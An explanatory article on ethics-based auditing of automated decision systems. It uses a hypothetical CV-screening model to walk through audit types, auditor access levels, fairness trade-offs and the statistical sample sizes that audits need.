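# Ethics-based auditing of machine learning systems: evidence, access and auditability

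## What an ethics-based audit is

An ethics-based audit is a structured check of whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with stated principles or norms. The entity may be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) give this definition in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, for software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, with little or no human involvement.

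Mökander and colleagues prefer "ethics-based" to "ethical" because an "ethical audit" could mean an audit conducted ethically. "Ethics-based" means that the audit is measured against a set of principles written beforehand. An organisation can adopt an existing set, such as the OECD's, or draft its own, and the auditor does not have to settle any dispute in moral philosophy before starting work. But an organisation with undemanding principles can pass easily. They accept this, and consider such an audit neither good in itself nor enough to guarantee a good outcome.

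The audit addresses the problem that outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows its AI principles just by reading them. By 2021 more than 75 organisations, including governments, companies and universities, had published AI guidelines. Most converge on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand a decision and find out who is responsible for it. Adoption is voluntary, and the wording is often loose enough to fit almost any practice. For example, "justice" covers several mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible. Mökander and colleagues describe the abuses that follow, such as "ethics shopping", where a company picks from different guidelines whatever justifies what it already does, and "ethics bluewashing", where it makes unsupported claims about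 its own conduct.

Automation makes the gap matter more. A human official can reconsider a rule when an unusual case comes up, whereas software applies whatever its designers built into it. The ethical thinking therefore has to happen during design, which outsiders rarely see.

### Where the idea comes from

Checking automated decisions is an old concern. In 1977 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, described a sample of 128 federal systems that issued payments, bills and supply orders by computer. Together they triggered more than 1.7 billion actions a year, worth over $40 billion. According to GAO's *Automated Decisionmaking and Computer-Related Crimes* (1977), staff reviewed none of this output by hand in 27% of the systems and less than a tenth of it in 33%. Wrong decisions cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars.

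That same year, *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (EDP Analyzer, 1977), an issue of a newsletter on electronic data processing (EDP), gave details. One Army system chose depots for overseas shipments without first checking whether the nearest depot could supply the goods, which wasted an estimated $900,000 a year in transport. The issue also reports that computer professionals surveyed by GAO recommended having people independent of the designers and users review the decision logic before launch and again soon after, with continued monitoring from then on. Internal auditors of the time tended instead to "audit around" the computer, comparing some outputs with expectations without examining the programs. By 1980 there were enough alternatives to survey, and *Auditability of Software* (Weiss, 1980) compared them by cost, timing and effectiveness. The standard in all this work was accuracy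 and reliability, and fairness to the people affected came into auditing from elsewhere.

The ethics-based audit came from social science. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study, a field experiment that measures discrimination. Researchers approach landlords or employers with applicants who are alike in all relevant respects but differ in, say, race, and compare how they are treated. Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), describes a hiring study in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more call-backs than similar ones with black-sounding names.

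Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying this method to internet platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which the airline had tuned to list its own flights first until a US regulator ordered the disclosure of such ranking rules in 1984. They described five designs: reading the platform's code, surveying its users, collecting results with automated queries, running fake accounts by script ("sock puppets"), and recruiting many people as testers. They thought the last was the most promising, mainly because human testers are unlikely to break the US computer misuse law that researchers using scripts risk breaking. They also expected platforms to resist such audits.

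The word "audit" covers two different activities. An accountant's audit depends on the auditee's cooperation and, if it goes well, reassures the people who rely on the accounts. Social scientists run audit studies without telling the subject, often to expose wrongdoing. Ethics-based auditing borrows from both, so a reader who hears that a system was "audited" should find out which kind of audit it was.

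### One model, three kinds of audit

Suppose a large retailer receives 40,000 job applications a year and uses a machine learning model to sort them. Engineers trained the model on ten years of CVs and the recruiters' decision on each. For every new CV, the model estimates the probability that a recruiter would have invited the applicant to an interview. It returns "interview" if that probability is above 0.6 and "reject" otherwise. The retailer has published the principle that it judges applicants on their ability to do the job, whatever their sex or ethnic origin.

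Many recruiters at many companies once read CVs, each judging them in their own way, but a single system may now screen applicants for many employers. Mökander observes that this tends to reduce random variation in decisions but also amplifies the effect of any bias in the system. Mökander and colleagues reserve the term ethics-based auditing for assessing what an organisation ought to do beyond its legal duties, but ethics and law overlap in hiring, and the same procedure can address both. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for bias before first use and every year afterwards.

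An auditor could approach the retailer's model in three ways. *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems* (Mittelstadt, 2016) describes them for systems that choose what people see online.

A functionality audit examines the reasons behind a model's decisions, for example to explain why it rejected an applicant or predict how it would treat a new CV. This is hard with machine learning because the model derives its rules from data, and those rules may not make sense to people.

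In a code audit, the auditor reads the source code. Large teams write this code over years, so untangling it takes great effort. Even a full reading may miss the fault. Sandvig and colleagues point out that no program will contain a line telling it to discriminate by race, and that the harm may appear only when the code is run on a particular set of data. The retailer's code might be a standard routine for fitting a model, and all the bias might come from the data, which records ten years of recruiters' decisions.

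An impact audit measures what kinds of effects a system's outputs have, how severe they are and how common. The auditor might compare the rates at which men and women get interviews, or submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. This type of audit needs the least inside knowledge of the three, and Mittelstadt notes that much of the work on auditing takes this form because auditors often cannot access the decision logic. It can show that the retailer breaks its principle, but not why, or which step in the model's development needs repair. Mökander and colleagues therefore want auditors to combine all three types.

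Machine learning systems need systematic checks because the people they affect are badly placed to notice problems. Mittelstadt compares a personalised profile with a car. A driver knows when the engine will not start, but a person whom software has misjudged usually sees nothing wrong. The retailer's rejected applicants would get the same letter whether the model was fair or biased.

### Codes of conduct, certificates and model evaluations

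The retailer's published principle is a code of conduct, or part of one. Publishing it does not prove that the retailer follows it, and demonstrating adherence is the central activity of an audit. A certificate is an official document in which a third party attests that an organisation has reached some status or level. An audit can provide the grounds for a certificate, but an organisation may also audit itself for internal purposes without seeking one.

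An audit is harder to distinguish from a model evaluation, partly because people use the terms loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as a kind of structured evaluation. In the narrower sense, an evaluation tests what a model does under set conditions, and its result is one piece of audit evidence among several. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against "abstraction errors", which means judging a whole system or organisation from a part tested in isolation. For example, the retailer's model might treat men and women alike while recruiters overrule its "interview" answers more often for women. Evaluations of the model would then find no problem, even though the retailer was breaking its principle.

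### Who does what

The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines, and it is accountable for how the system behaves. Its management is primarily responsible for finding and fixing ethical problems. The auditor verifies the auditee's claims and checks that the records are good enough to answer later questions from authorities or applicants. The auditor only provides information, and Mökander and colleagues state that an audit does not tell managers how to act on its findings. The regulator monitors compliance on behalf of the government and the people affected by the system's decisions.

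The auditor must be independent of the managers responsible for the system. If the person checking the CV model reported to the head of recruitment, who wants vacancies filled quickly, an awkward finding might be suppressed. Independence lowers the risk of such collusion and keeps roles distinct, so that others can work out who was responsible for what after a failure. However, *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) allows the auditor to be a specially designated function inside a large organisation, provided that it works independently of day-to-day management.

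An external auditor comes from outside the auditee and may be commissioned (paid by the auditee) or uncommissioned, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit group acting on its own initiative. (Cen and Alur use "external" only for commissioned auditors and call the others "third-party".) A commissioned auditor usually works under a contract that sets the audit's scope, and could lose the auditee as a client. Financial auditing addresses this dependence partly through public bodies that oversee auditors, such as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. AI auditing has been slow to adopt similar oversight. In 2021, Mökander and Floridi listed the lack of clarity about who audits whom among the field's open problems, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors".

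### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on what the auditee lets them see. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, illustrated below for the CV-screening model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the values it computes while processing an input.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example with the CV-screening model |
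|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else | Submits two CVs that differ only in the first name; both come back "interview" |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities | Learns that the two CVs scored 0.93 and 0.62, so that one barely passed |
| White-box | The model's weights, architecture and internal activations | Looks for an internal signal that tracks the applicant's sex, alters it and sees whether the answer changes |
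| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results and staff | Reads the old recruiting decisions in the training data and asks who set the cut-off at 0.6, and why |

Anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has black-box access to it, as Cen and Alur point out. Grey-box access lets an auditor see more of the model, and white-box access more still. Outside-the-box access covers information such as the decisions that went into training, which an auditor may not know even with every weight of the CV model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access", which lets the auditor run any analysis on the model indirectly without being able to copy its weights. This addresses a common objection from companies, which fear leaks.

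Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur want black-box access as the minimum for every audit. They argue that its results clearly reflect the system itself and that the same test works on very different models. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with white-box and outside-the-box access can examine a system far more thoroughly. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

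### Safety frameworks

The same method can apply to frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Many of their promises about severe risks take the form of a safety framework, a published policy on how the developer will test for such risks and respond to the results. Typically, the developer names a danger, such as a model that could give an attacker serious help in breaking into computer networks, describes tests for that ability, and sets a threshold for the results. It commits to some action if a model reaches the threshold, such as guarding the model's weights more closely or delaying release. An auditor can check these conditions and duties against evidence more easily than a word like "justice", although the developer writes the tests and thresholds as well as the promise.

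Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine frontier developers against their own stated safety and security policies, as well as regulation and industry best practice. They want the audit to cover the whole company, including models used only internally, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. An auditor with enough access to the model could rerun the hacking tests and see whether the result crosses the threshold, but would need minutes, emails and interviews with staff to learn whether managers had seen that result before they approved the release.

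## Theory: turning a principle into checks at each stage of development

The retailer's principle is that it judges applicants on their ability to do the job, whatever their sex or ethnic origin. Auditors can't test this principle until someone defines "ability" and decides which applicants to compare and how large a difference counts. An audit criterion is a statement precise enough for evidence to support or contradict it. The theory of ethics-based auditing is largely about how to turn principles into criteria, and who should write the criteria and when.

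### The eight steps

Mökander and colleagues reviewed the audit procedures available in 2021 and found that they converge on one sequence, which the Information Accountability Foundation, a non-profit group working on data policy, had summarised in 2019. For the CV-screening model it would run as follows:

1. Describe the system's purpose. The retailer writes that the model selects people for a first interview and does not make job offers.
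2. Define the standards or verifiable criteria for judging it. One might be that women get the answer "interview" at no less than 80% of the rate for men.
3. Disclose the process, with a full account of the data and the parties involved. This covers the ten years of CVs, the recruiters whose decisions the model learned from, and any outside supplier.
4. Assess the effects on individuals, communities and the environment.
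5. Evaluate whether the benefits and the reduced risks justify using the system.
6. Determine how far the system is reliable, safe and transparent.
7. Document the results and the considerations behind them.
8. Reflect and evaluate again periodically.

Step 5 allows the retailer to conclude that it should not use the model at all. Step 2 turns the principle into a check, but the list gives no method for doing this. The 80% in the example comes from the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that the rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If 20% of the retailer's male applicants get an interview, at least 16% of the women must get one to meet the threshold. Galdón-Clavell (2026) used the same benchmark in *Applied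 and Filtered*, an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, while noting that neither EU nor Spanish law sets an equivalent figure. The 80% figure is a convention, and another employer could defend 90%, so the record should include the reasons for the chosen threshold.

### Where the auditor looks, and how

In a companion article, Mökander and Axente list eleven "intervention points" where a decision can still shape how a system behaves. Seven concern the whole organisation: its statement of values, codes of conduct, ethics boards, consultation with the people affected, staff training, incentives, and channels for reporting concerns. The other four are product development, deployment and redesign, periodic audits, and monitoring of outputs. Each point comes with questions. At product development, for example, the auditor asks which trade-offs the designers made and why.

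Incentives are on the list because they affect how people use a system. If the retailer pays recruiters a bonus for filling vacancies within two weeks, they have a reason to accept even an odd shortlist from the model. Mökander and Axente observe that many of the eleven points already exist in most companies, so an audit can connect existing controls without adding a new layer of management. They leave the amount of documentation needed to the circumstances of each case, which gives the auditor much discretion.

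Mökander and colleagues also propose seven criteria for the audit procedure itself. It should be:

- holistic, treating the system as part of a wider organisation and society
- traceable, so that others can later see who decided what
- accountable, linking unethical behaviour to proportionate sanctions
- strategic, fitting the company's policies and incentives
- dialectic, meaning that auditor and auditee work through the questions together
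- continuous, following the system's effects over time
- a driver of redesign, feeding its findings into the next version

Mökander and colleagues call the list aspirational and do not expect any procedure to meet all seven criteria at once. Traceability does not require publishing everything, since an audit file may contain personal data or trade secrets. Collaboration is also in tension with accountability, because an auditor who helped design a remedy will later have to judge it. Mökander and colleagues warn that auditors may go easy on clients, and suggest revoking the licences of both the auditor and the system owner when a system fails, which would require a body that issues licences.

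### An internal audit before launch

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) give a fuller guide to the documents that such an audit should produce. Most of the team worked at Google, and their procedure is for a company's own employees, who audit a product while colleagues are still building it. These employees can inspect the training data and advise against launching, whereas external auditors tend to arrive after launch and often see only outputs. The framework is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

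| Stage | What the auditors do | What the stage must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Confirm the principles and the intended use; look for harms in similar products | Ethical review of the use case and social impact assessment (auditors); statement of principles and product requirements (product team) |
| Mapping | Find out who built what; interview them; begin listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, map of the development process, overview of the engineering, review of past design records, interview findings |
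| Collecting artefacts | Gather the documents that development should have left, and note gaps | Checklist (auditors); model cards and datasheets (product team) |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures on the list | Test results and a chart ranking each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to do | Final risk analysis, repair plan (joint), design history file, summary report |

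A datasheet describes how a dataset was created and what it contains. A model card describes a model's intended use and how well it performs for different groups. The list of possible failures follows failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team works out in advance how a product could go wrong and what the consequences would be. The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must keep evidence of every design decision. For an AI product, it should let a later reader reconstruct who made which decisions.

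Raji and colleagues apply the framework to two invented products. One is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The mapping stage identifies a risk that it may fail people with autism or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual. The remedy is to retrain the model on more varied faces and make the smile trigger opt-in. The other product screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the company may decide at the reflection stage to cancel the project. Because both products are invented, they cannot show that the procedure improves real ones, which would have to be tested in company trials.

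Safety engineers usually define a level of risk below which they tolerate a hazard. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that ethics has no such agreed levels, though they think people could develop them. Without them, auditors who find that a classifier works less well for one group can't give engineers an agreed standard for how close to parity is close enough. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and they see internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks.

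### The CV-screening model from design to monitoring

With these pieces, the retailer's principle can become a set of criteria. The table below illustrates this for "fair treatment" of men and women. A real audit would need similar rows for ethnic origin.

| Stage | Criterion | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Every input to the model relates to a requirement of the job | Compare the inputs with the job description; ask managers to justify each one | Requirements document with the chosen definition of fairness, the threshold and the reasons |
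| Data | The old interview decisions did not favour men over equally able women | Have assessors re-grade a sample of old CVs without names and compare | Datasheet with the source of the CVs, known gaps and the re-grading results |
| Training | The model does not penalise signs of an applicant's sex | Change only those signs in a CV and see whether the score moves | Model card; log of each version and what changed |
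| Testing | Women's interview rate is at least 80% of men's, overall and in each job type, and the model identifies able applicants | Run the model on new CVs that independent assessors have graded | Test report with group sizes, margins of error and failures |
| Deployment | Recruiters overrule "interview" answers equally often for men and women | Compare override rates; read a sample of the reasons | Log of scores, overrides and changes to the 0.6 cut-off; name of the manager who approved the launch |
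| Monitoring | The 80% ratio holds in every quarter | Recalculate it each quarter; send an alert if it falls short | Output logs, alerts, complaints and the action that followed |

This model is most likely to break the principle at the data stage, because the recruiters' decisions it learned from may not show who could do the job. If the recruiters undervalued women, a model that does the same will score perfectly when tested against their old decisions. Altering the data to make the groups look equal can hide the problem. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and others that used an experiment on age discrimination in hiring. After the researchers equalised the proportion of positive outcomes across groups, the classifiers looked unbiased on the usual measures. But when the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data, the classifiers still showed a disparity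 of 10 percentage points. The table includes independent assessors for this reason.

A model can still learn to discriminate by sex during training after the field for sex is deleted. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites the internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". That word can indicate an applicant's sex without a separate field, as when a CV lists "captain of the women's chess club".

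The testing row also includes a check of whether the model can do its task. A model that picks CVs at random would treat men and women alike, but it would still break a promise to judge people on ability. *Fairness Is Not Enough* calls this the "illusion of neutrality", where a tool may look unbiased because it is not competent at the task.

The testing criterion covers each job type because an overall figure can hide a gap. In the Barcelona audit, men and women did about equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men, just under the four-fifths threshold. Ratios for small groups are erratic, so auditors use statistical tests to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, similarly notes that an assessment may predict performance well on average but still exclude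 a disabled person for reasons unrelated to the job.

The same review recommends asking at which stage a disparity enters. This includes whether the software passes cases to people at comparable rates across groups, and whether people overrule it at comparable rates. Answering these questions requires records made at the time. In Barcelona, the agency's analysts chose search keywords for each vacancy and then picked candidates from the results. Galdón-Clavell found no record of how they chose the keywords or why they left particular candidates out, so an auditor could measure the outcome of these steps but could not inspect the choices. The retailer's recruiters would need to log their overrides from the first day, because a later audit cannot recover unlogged ones.

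### Language models: three layers

The table covers the case where one company designs, trains and uses the model. This is rarely so for large language models, which produce text and can handle many kinds of task. For example, a developer trains the model, a software firm builds a recruitment tool on it, and the retailer buys the tool. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) therefore divides the work into three audits.

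A governance audit examines the developer as an organisation. The auditor reviews its management and quality controls, records in order how the model was developed, and identifies who is responsible for what. This requires the deepest access, including access to documents, staff and training data. The full report goes to the developer's directors and usually stays private.

A model audit tests the language model before anyone adapts it to a product. Since the auditor cannot know every later use, the tests should cover properties that matter ethically, that carry over to products built on the model, and that existing tools can measure. The suggested minimum is to test performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security (how hard it is to extract personal data from the model) and truthfulness. These measurements have limits. For example, TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in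 38 subject areas, gives a percentage score for truthfulness, but a high score does not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field.

An application audit examines the finished recruitment tool. The auditor first checks whether the tool's purpose is lawful, ethical and within the uses the developer intended, then measures its effects before launch and continuously afterwards. Black-box access is often enough. Mökander and his co-authors would check for unjust discrimination mainly at this level, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country. A model audit might find that the language model associates "nurse" with women, but whether this harms the retailer's applicants depends on how the tool uses the model.

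The results of each audit inform the others. The model audit lists known weaknesses, and the application auditor checks whether the software firm allowed for them. Logs from the tool go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a process for acting on them. Under the proposal, governance and model audits would be compulsory for everyone who develops and distributes such models, while application audits would be used more selectively. The proposal leaves open who should carry out the audits. A clean audit of the language model gives the retailer little evidence about its own hiring, so it still needs most of the rows in the table above.

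### When definitions of fairness conflict

The testing row compared interview rates. Other definitions of fair treatment are just as natural, and a model usually cannot satisfy them all.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 50 of the men and 20 of the women could do it well. These proportions, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The model selects 50 men for interview, of whom 40 are able, and 20 women, of whom 16 are able. It treats the sexes alike in two ways, since 80% of the people it selects in each group are able, and it selects 80% of the able people in each group. But it also selects 10 of the 50 unsuitable men (20%) and only 4 of the 80 unsuitable women (5%), so an unsuitable man is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable woman. The women's interview rate is 0.4 of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule.

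The retailer could change how many women it selects. The table leaves the men's results alone and shows what happens under three definitions.

| What the retailer equalises | Women selected | Able people among those selected (men / women) | Unsuitable people selected (men / women) | Interview rate (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the answer "interview" | 16 able, 4 unsuitable | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 50% / 20% |
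| Error rates | 16 able, 16 unsuitable | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 32% |
| Interview rates | 20 able, 30 unsuitable | 80% / 40% | 20% / 37.5% | 50% / 50% |

Every repair breaks something else. The last row even assumes that the model finds every able woman.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

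Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of selected people who are able, FNR (false negative rate) is the share of able people the model rejects, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of unsuitable people it selects. The equation follows from counting. Out of N applicants, the model selects Np(1 − FNR) able people, and for each of them it selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people. Dividing the total number of unsuitable people selected by the N(1 − p) unsuitable applicants gives the FPR. For the men in the first row this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for the women it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups and p differs, FPR must differ too, unless the model selects no unsuitable people or no able ones.

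Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were correct. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that was equally reliable for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

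In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. Their first condition is calibration, which means that in each group about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be able. The other two are that able people have the same average score in both groups, and that unsuitable people do too. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, so the retailer would face the same trade-off if it went back to human recruiters.

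The conflict is less absolute in practice. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research in which several definitions could be approximately met together if small violations were tolerated, more so with better models. Consistent with this, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. With base rates as far apart as 50% and 20%, the retailer has to choose between the definitions.

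The retailer cannot avoid choosing a definition of fairness by adding more definitions to the checklist. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a model that passes any finite list of fairness criteria will still fail some other criterion, even when base rates are equal. Their notion of a criterion is very broad. If men's CVs mention football more often than women's, that difference alone violates one, though few people would call it unfair. The theorem therefore does not show that every model is unjust, but it does mean that an auditor can certify only the criteria on the list. It is sensible to name the chosen definition in the design record and report results for the main alternatives beside it, because a single figure can hide what the retailer gave up.

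### Principles that a company picks for itself

Since the retailer writes its own principles, it could define fair treatment as having no field for sex in the model. It would then pass immediately, even if other details still indicated sex, as in the chess captain example. Or it could calculate several measures and publish whichever came out best, which in the first row of the table would be the 80%. This is easier because the competing definitions of fairness are all respectable, and a model that fails one may well satisfy another.

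Mökander and colleagues reply that an audit takes a predefined set of principles as given, provided they are coherent and justifiable. Once a company publishes its principles, outsiders can hold it to them, and Mökander and Axente think this publicity may counteract ethics shopping.

The reply deals well with vagueness but less well with self-interest. The retailer can write down its definition, comparison groups and threshold during design, before any results exist, and the auditor can check the date on the document. An auditor can also test whether a set of criteria is coherent, for instance by showing that the base rates make it impossible to meet two of them together. But someone has to judge whether the criteria are "justifiable", and the theory does not specify who. Management writes the principles, the auditor measures against them, and the rejected applicants have a say only if the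 company consults them. Mökander and Floridi call the choice between incompatible definitions "a fundamentally political question" and hope for resolutions that are at least publicly defensible.

Mökander and Axente want regulators to advise on how to rank conflicting definitions and an independent body to approve the audit procedures. Both measures would limit a company's discretion. But ethics-based audits, as they define them, are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the advice can ignore it. Mökander warns in his thesis that without a shared understanding of what these audits are, they may create "a false sense of security". A company could label any of the three versions of the model in the table above "audited for fairness".

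## Theory: what counts as evidence and what makes a system auditable

Once the retailer has settled its criteria, someone has to check whether the hiring system meets them. Test results are only one kind of evidence, and each kind can mislead.

### Kinds of evidence

In a behavioural test, the auditor gives inputs to the finished model and records the outputs. If changing only the name on a CV changes the output from "interview" to "reject", the name affects the model's output, whatever its developers intended. Generalising from the inputs tried is risky, because the same model might also mark down CVs with career breaks, and an auditor who varied only names would not notice.

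Documents such as risk assessments, model cards and minutes can prove what people knew and decided at a given time. But model cards and datasheets describe a system only at the time they are written, and staff often compile them by hand from internal notes (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*). An accurate card may be wrong within a few months.

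Logs record events as they happen, so they can establish the order of events and the settings in force on a given day. They do not establish causes, however. If women's interview rate fell the day after a software update, the update might be the cause, but so might a different mix of women applying that week. Logs also omit events they were not set up to record.

Code and version records show how developers built a system and what they changed. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 used a formula that gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An early review of the formula might have led the company to justify the weighting or drop it. However, one training procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor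 cannot tell exactly how the final model behaves from the procedure alone.

Training data has the same weakness. It can show that a group is underrepresented or that past decisions were skewed, but two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness. Skewed data is a reason to test the model for bias, but an auditor needs to test it even when the data is balanced.

Interviews are often the only way to learn why someone made a choice, such as setting the retailer's cut-off at 0.6. But people forget, and they tend to describe their own decisions favourably. An auditor should compare their accounts with records from before anyone expected an audit.

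### What makes evidence good

Evidence has to be relevant to the criterion. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, study robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. They stress that evidence of robustness applies only to the kind of change tested. For example, an image classifier that copes with random noise may still fail in fog. Evidence also has to be sufficient, which is partly a statistical question, and reliable, so that another auditor who repeated the work would reach the same result.

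The auditor should know where the evidence came from. For a dataset, this means knowing its sources, how it was processed, the basis for its labels and its known limitations. If the firm that sold the hiring tool picked the test CVs, the auditor needs to know how it picked them.

Finally, the evidence must concern the system in use. Ojewale and colleagues want records that link the approved version of a model to each place where it runs, and to the settings that shape its behaviour. If the auditor tests version 3 of the CV model in January and the supplier installs version 4 in February, the January results describe a model that is no longer in use. Results can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because different people start to apply.

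Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. Two respondents pointed out a gap, which led to a 44th requirement that auditors identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on and say how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion. The survey shows that practitioners find the list sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow it find more faults.

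### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur show how to treat an audit as a statistical test. They write the requirement as a function g, and a system f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. In the retailer's case, g could be the gap between men's and women's interview rates minus the largest gap the retailer will tolerate. If the rates are 50% and 42% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, g is 0.03 and the system fails.

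The auditor sees only a sample of cases and cannot know the true rates, so the outcome depends partly on what the auditor assumes at the start. This starting assumption is the null hypothesis, and the auditor keeps it unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Cen and Alur compare it to a legal presumption:

| | Presumption of compliance | Presumption of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | g(f) ≤ 0 | g(f) > 0 |
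| Who bears the burden of proof | The auditor | The company |
| False positive (wrongly rejecting the null) | Failing a system that complies | Passing a system that does not |
| False negative (wrongly keeping the null) | Passing a system that does not comply | Failing a system that does |

Auditors usually cap the false positive rate, often at 5%, and then look for the test with the most power, which is the chance of rejecting the null when it is false. The choice of presumption therefore determines whom the cap protects. With a presumption of compliance, the cap protects companies from failing an audit unfairly, and a company gains by handing over as little data as possible. If the presumption is reversed, an inconclusive audit counts as a failure, so the company has a reason to share more data.

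The rules for New York City's Local Law 144 require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" bias audit but don't name the null hypothesis. A test reaches significance only by rejecting the null, so if the auditor presumes compliance and the hiring tool is fair, no amount of data can produce a significant result confirming that it is fair. The rules also bar auditors from using inferred sex or ethnicity, so even a large employer may have too few usable records if many applicants left those fields blank.

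Cen and Alur do not favour one presumption for every case. They also acknowledge that such a test might not show whether the model treated a particular applicant unreasonably.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the retailer's model selects 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, and the auditor presumes that there is no gap. How many cases would reveal it? *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes in medical research, gives a standard approximation for comparing two proportions:

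n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases needed in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. For a significance level of 5%, z₁ is 1.960, and for a power of 80%, z₂ is 0.842. The numerator is (1.386 + 0.595)², or about 3.92. Dividing by 0.05² gives about 1,570 men and 1,570 women.

Detecting a 10-point gap would require a sample of about 390 per group, because doubling the gap cuts the required sample to roughly a quarter. With 200 per group, an auditor would detect a 5-point gap about 17% of the time. An auditor who presumed compliance unless the test detected a gap would therefore usually pass the model.

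If the retailer's 40,000 applications a year come equally from men and women and are spread evenly across 25 types of job, each type attracts only 800 women a year. Testing every job type separately also creates false alarms. Even if the model were perfectly fair, 25 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant gap 72% of the time. Auditors can correct for this by setting a stricter level for each test, but they then need more cases. Cen and Alur add that reusing the same data in successive audits invalidates the basic guarantees.

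Many audits look for rare failures and find none. Suppose an auditor picks 300 real CVs at random, makes a copy of each with a different name, and finds that the model's answer never changes. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is π, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives the upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical trials:

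upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 300 this is 0.99%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. At that rate, a name could still change the answer for almost 400 of the retailer's applicants a year. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

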